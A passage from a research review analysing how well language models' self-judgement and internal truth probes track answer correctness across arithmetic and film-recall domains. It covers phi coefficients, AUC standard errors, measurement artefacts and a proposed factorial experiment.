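Applied questions did reliably better than every other group except factual recall. No other pair of groups differed reliably, so the gap between factual recall and formal reasoning could be due to chance. Difficulty does not explain the order in any simple way, because the applied questions had the lowest accuracy of the six groups.

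The average order is weak evidence about any one model. When Cacioli split the questions at random and compared a model's six scores in the two halves, the median correlation was only 0.16. The groups may also be too loose to count as domains. Across models, scores for two subjects in the same group were no more alike than scores for subjects in different groups.

Lu's counts allow a similar comparison for self-judgement. The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no labels:

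$$\varphi = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}.$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of correct answers that the model endorsed and rejected, and $c$ and $d$ are the same for wrong answers. For Qwen2.5-7B on arithmetic, the counts are 2,139, 168, 1,719 and 588, so

$$\varphi = \frac{2139 \times 588 - 168 \times 1719}{\sqrt{2307 \times 2307 \times 3858 \times 756}} \approx 0.25.$$

The table gives this correlation for all four models, calculated from the counts in Lu's supplement. The last two columns show how well the correctness direction ranked the conflict cases when Lu fitted and tested it in the same domain.

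| Model | Phi, arithmetic | Phi, films | Correctness AUC, arithmetic | Correctness AUC, films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.476 | 0.483 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.693 | 0.219 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.422 | 0.315 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.395 | 0.352 |

Self-judgement followed correctness more closely on films than on arithmetic in three models, including Qwen2.5-7B, but the reverse was true in Qwen2.5-14B, which belongs to the same family. How closely the two labels agree therefore depends on the combination of model and domain.

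These values come from a filtered sample in which exactly half of the answers are correct and the model was confident in every verdict. The confidence filter makes little difference to the ranking. With every verdict included, the correlations for Qwen2.5-14B are 0.37 on arithmetic and 0.26 on films. The other three models still have higher correlations on films than on arithmetic, though Llama's are almost equal (0.26 and 0.24).

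The share of correct answers matters more. If Qwen2.5-14B endorsed correct and wrong answers at the same rates as in the sample, but got 90% of arithmetic questions and 30% of film questions right, the correlations would be 0.21 for arithmetic and 0.25 for film, the same order as in the other models. The reversal in Lu's sample might therefore not appear in ordinary use.

The strength of this link does not explain Lu's results on the conflict cases. Balancing the four kinds of answer removes the link's effect on the correctness direction, but it hardly changed the reversal. Across the eight combinations in the table, the correlation between phi and the correctness AUC is about −0.30, and it weakens to −0.06 without Llama's arithmetic answers. The link could matter much more in studies that label answers only as correct or wrong, because those studies do not balance the labels.

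### Artefacts of measurement

Some differences between domains may come from how researchers collect and label the answers, and length is an obvious candidate. All the large differences in length between Lu's two kinds of conflict case were on arithmetic, while on films no model's difference reached 0.2 standard deviations. A direction that partly tracked length would therefore affect the arithmetic results much more than the film results.

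The choice of layer can also favour one domain. Poulis and colleagues found that probes for simple facts worked from early or middle layers, while probes for arithmetic became accurate much later. A researcher who tests only a middle layer might therefore miss a truth signal for arithmetic that appears in later layers. The prompt matters too. Asking the model whether a statement was correct changed the probes' directions, and probes trained on two-operation calculations then transferred much better to simple facts. If a researcher uses one prompt for facts and another for calculations, the effect of the prompts could look like a difference between domains.

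Errors in the answer key weaken results more in some domains than in others. If a perfect truth probe gives every correct answer the same high score, but a share $e$ of the endorsed answers labelled wrong are really correct, the probe's AUC on the conflict cases falls to $1 - e/2$. In the earlier example, where a third of that group was correct, a perfect probe would score only 0.83. Ghosh and colleagues found such errors in mathematics. In Lu's data they are more likely in the film domain, because an unusual spelling of an actor's name counts as wrong. Such errors could make a good truth probe look mediocre, but they could not push a perfect probe's AUC below 0.5.

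The number of conflict cases limits precision, and the smaller of the two groups matters most. For an uninformative score, the standard error of the AUC with groups of $n_1$ and $n_2$ answers is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1 + n_2 + 1}{12\, n_1 n_2}}.$$

Llama's film answers include 1,853 that were correct but rejected and 293 that were wrong but endorsed, which gives the AUC a standard error of about 0.02. In one of Lu's tests of OLMo on MMLU, the two groups contained 4 and 857 answers, so the standard error is about 0.15 and even an AUC of 0.75 could easily be due to chance.

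How often a model endorses its own answers also affects phi, the measured correlation between self-judgement and correctness. If half of the answers are correct and the model endorses a share $m$ of all answers, with $m$ above one half, phi can be at most $\sqrt{(1-m)/m}$. For $m$ below one half, the fraction is inverted. Qwen2.5-7B endorsed 84% of its arithmetic answers and 62% of its film answers, so the maximum values are 0.44 and 0.78. Its actual correlations, 0.25 for arithmetic and 0.45 for film, are 56% and 58% of these maxima. Most of the difference between the two correlations may therefore come from the model endorsing its arithmetic answers more often.

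Dividing by the maximum is a crude correction, but it changes the results for the other models too. On films, all four models reach between 52% and 58% of the maximum. On arithmetic, the shares are 15% for OLMo, 27% for Llama, 56% for Qwen2.5-7B and 62% for Qwen2.5-14B. The models therefore seem about equally good at judging their film answers but differ greatly at judging their arithmetic.

The wording of the question about belief can change which answers count as conflict cases. With a yes-or-no question, Lu found that OLMo rejected 70 correct MMLU answers and endorsed 128 wrong ones. When the model had to reply X or Y about answers from the same set, the counts were 4 and 857. For Qwen2.5-7B, the shift was in the opposite direction, with rejected correct answers rising from 112 to 260 and endorsed wrong answers falling from 189 to 32.

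Measures of stated confidence are just as sensitive to format. Twenty of the models in Cacioli's atlas were also tested on a separate set of questions where they had to keep or withdraw each answer. Their performance on that test did not correlate with how well their stated confidence worked on MMLU. Software can also distort the results. In the first version of the atlas, the program recorded a confidence of 50 for 980 of GPT-oss-120B's 1,500 replies because it could not find a number. With those filled-in values, the model's AUC was 0.530. Without them, it was 0.800.

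### Why two domains and four models cannot decide

Arithmetic and film recall differ in almost every property discussed here, so any of those differences could explain a difference in separability equally well. Testing more models would show how widely the difference in separability holds, but not which property produces it. With only domain averages, estimating the separate effects of six properties requires at least seven domains, and more to distinguish the effects from noise.

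Four models are also too few to explain why models differ. Llama-3.1-8B stands out for its correctness direction on arithmetic, and Qwen2.5-14B for labels that agree more closely on arithmetic than on films. Either exception could come from the model's size, its training or the selection of questions.

Combining the studies does not solve the problem, because they measure different things. Poulis et al. and Haller et al. probed statements that the models did not write. Ashuach et al. made their predictions before the model answered. Only Lu recorded both correctness and self-judgement for answers that the models wrote, and only in two domains.

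### A study that could separate the explanations

A better experiment would create many small domains from the same material, such as film casts, and vary their properties independently. Some questions would ask for a single actor and others for the number of listed actors who appeared in a film. The model would write out its working in half of the cases. The questions could also vary in how familiar their wording is, how long their answers are, and whether they have a tempting wrong answer.

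These five choices give 32 combinations. A balanced selection of 16 is enough to estimate the effect of each property if the properties do not interact strongly. With 100 conflict cases of each kind in every combination, the standard error of one AUC would be about 0.04. Each property's effect is the difference in mean AUC between eight combinations and the other eight. This has a standard error of about 0.02, so a difference of 0.10 would be easy to detect.

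Most of the work would be collecting the conflict cases. Qwen2.5-7B produced 168 correct but rejected answers from 5,549 arithmetic problems in Lu's data, so 100 such cases would take about 3,300 problems. OLMo produced 116 wrong but endorsed answers from 17,856 film questions, so 100 of those would take about 15,400 questions. At these rates, collecting 100 cases for each of 16 combinations would take between 53,000 and 246,000 questions per model. A program could generate that many from a database, and the open models in these experiments are small enough to answer them.

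Researchers cannot set the kind of error or a model's private knowledge by choosing questions, but they can influence both through training. They could control the strength of a false association by training a model on invented film casts and making some films appear repeatedly alongside an actor who is not in the cast. To test whether private knowledge changes the result, they could train a second model on different casts, so that each model has facts the other lacks. To hold the link between the labels constant, they could select training answers so that phi is the same in every combination.

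Each answer would need a correctness label and a self-judgement from at least two reply formats, and people would need to check the grades of the conflict cases. The researchers would fit both the balanced contrasts and logistic regressions, choose layers using separate questions, and report conflict ordering and conditional prediction for each combination. If having the model write out its working removed the difference between one-step and many-step questions, this would support the explanation based on storing intermediate results. If the results changed more with the reply format than with any property of the questions, much of the apparent difference between domains would come from how researchers ask for self-judgement. Several model families would have to answer the same questions, because a property that matters in one model may not matter in another.
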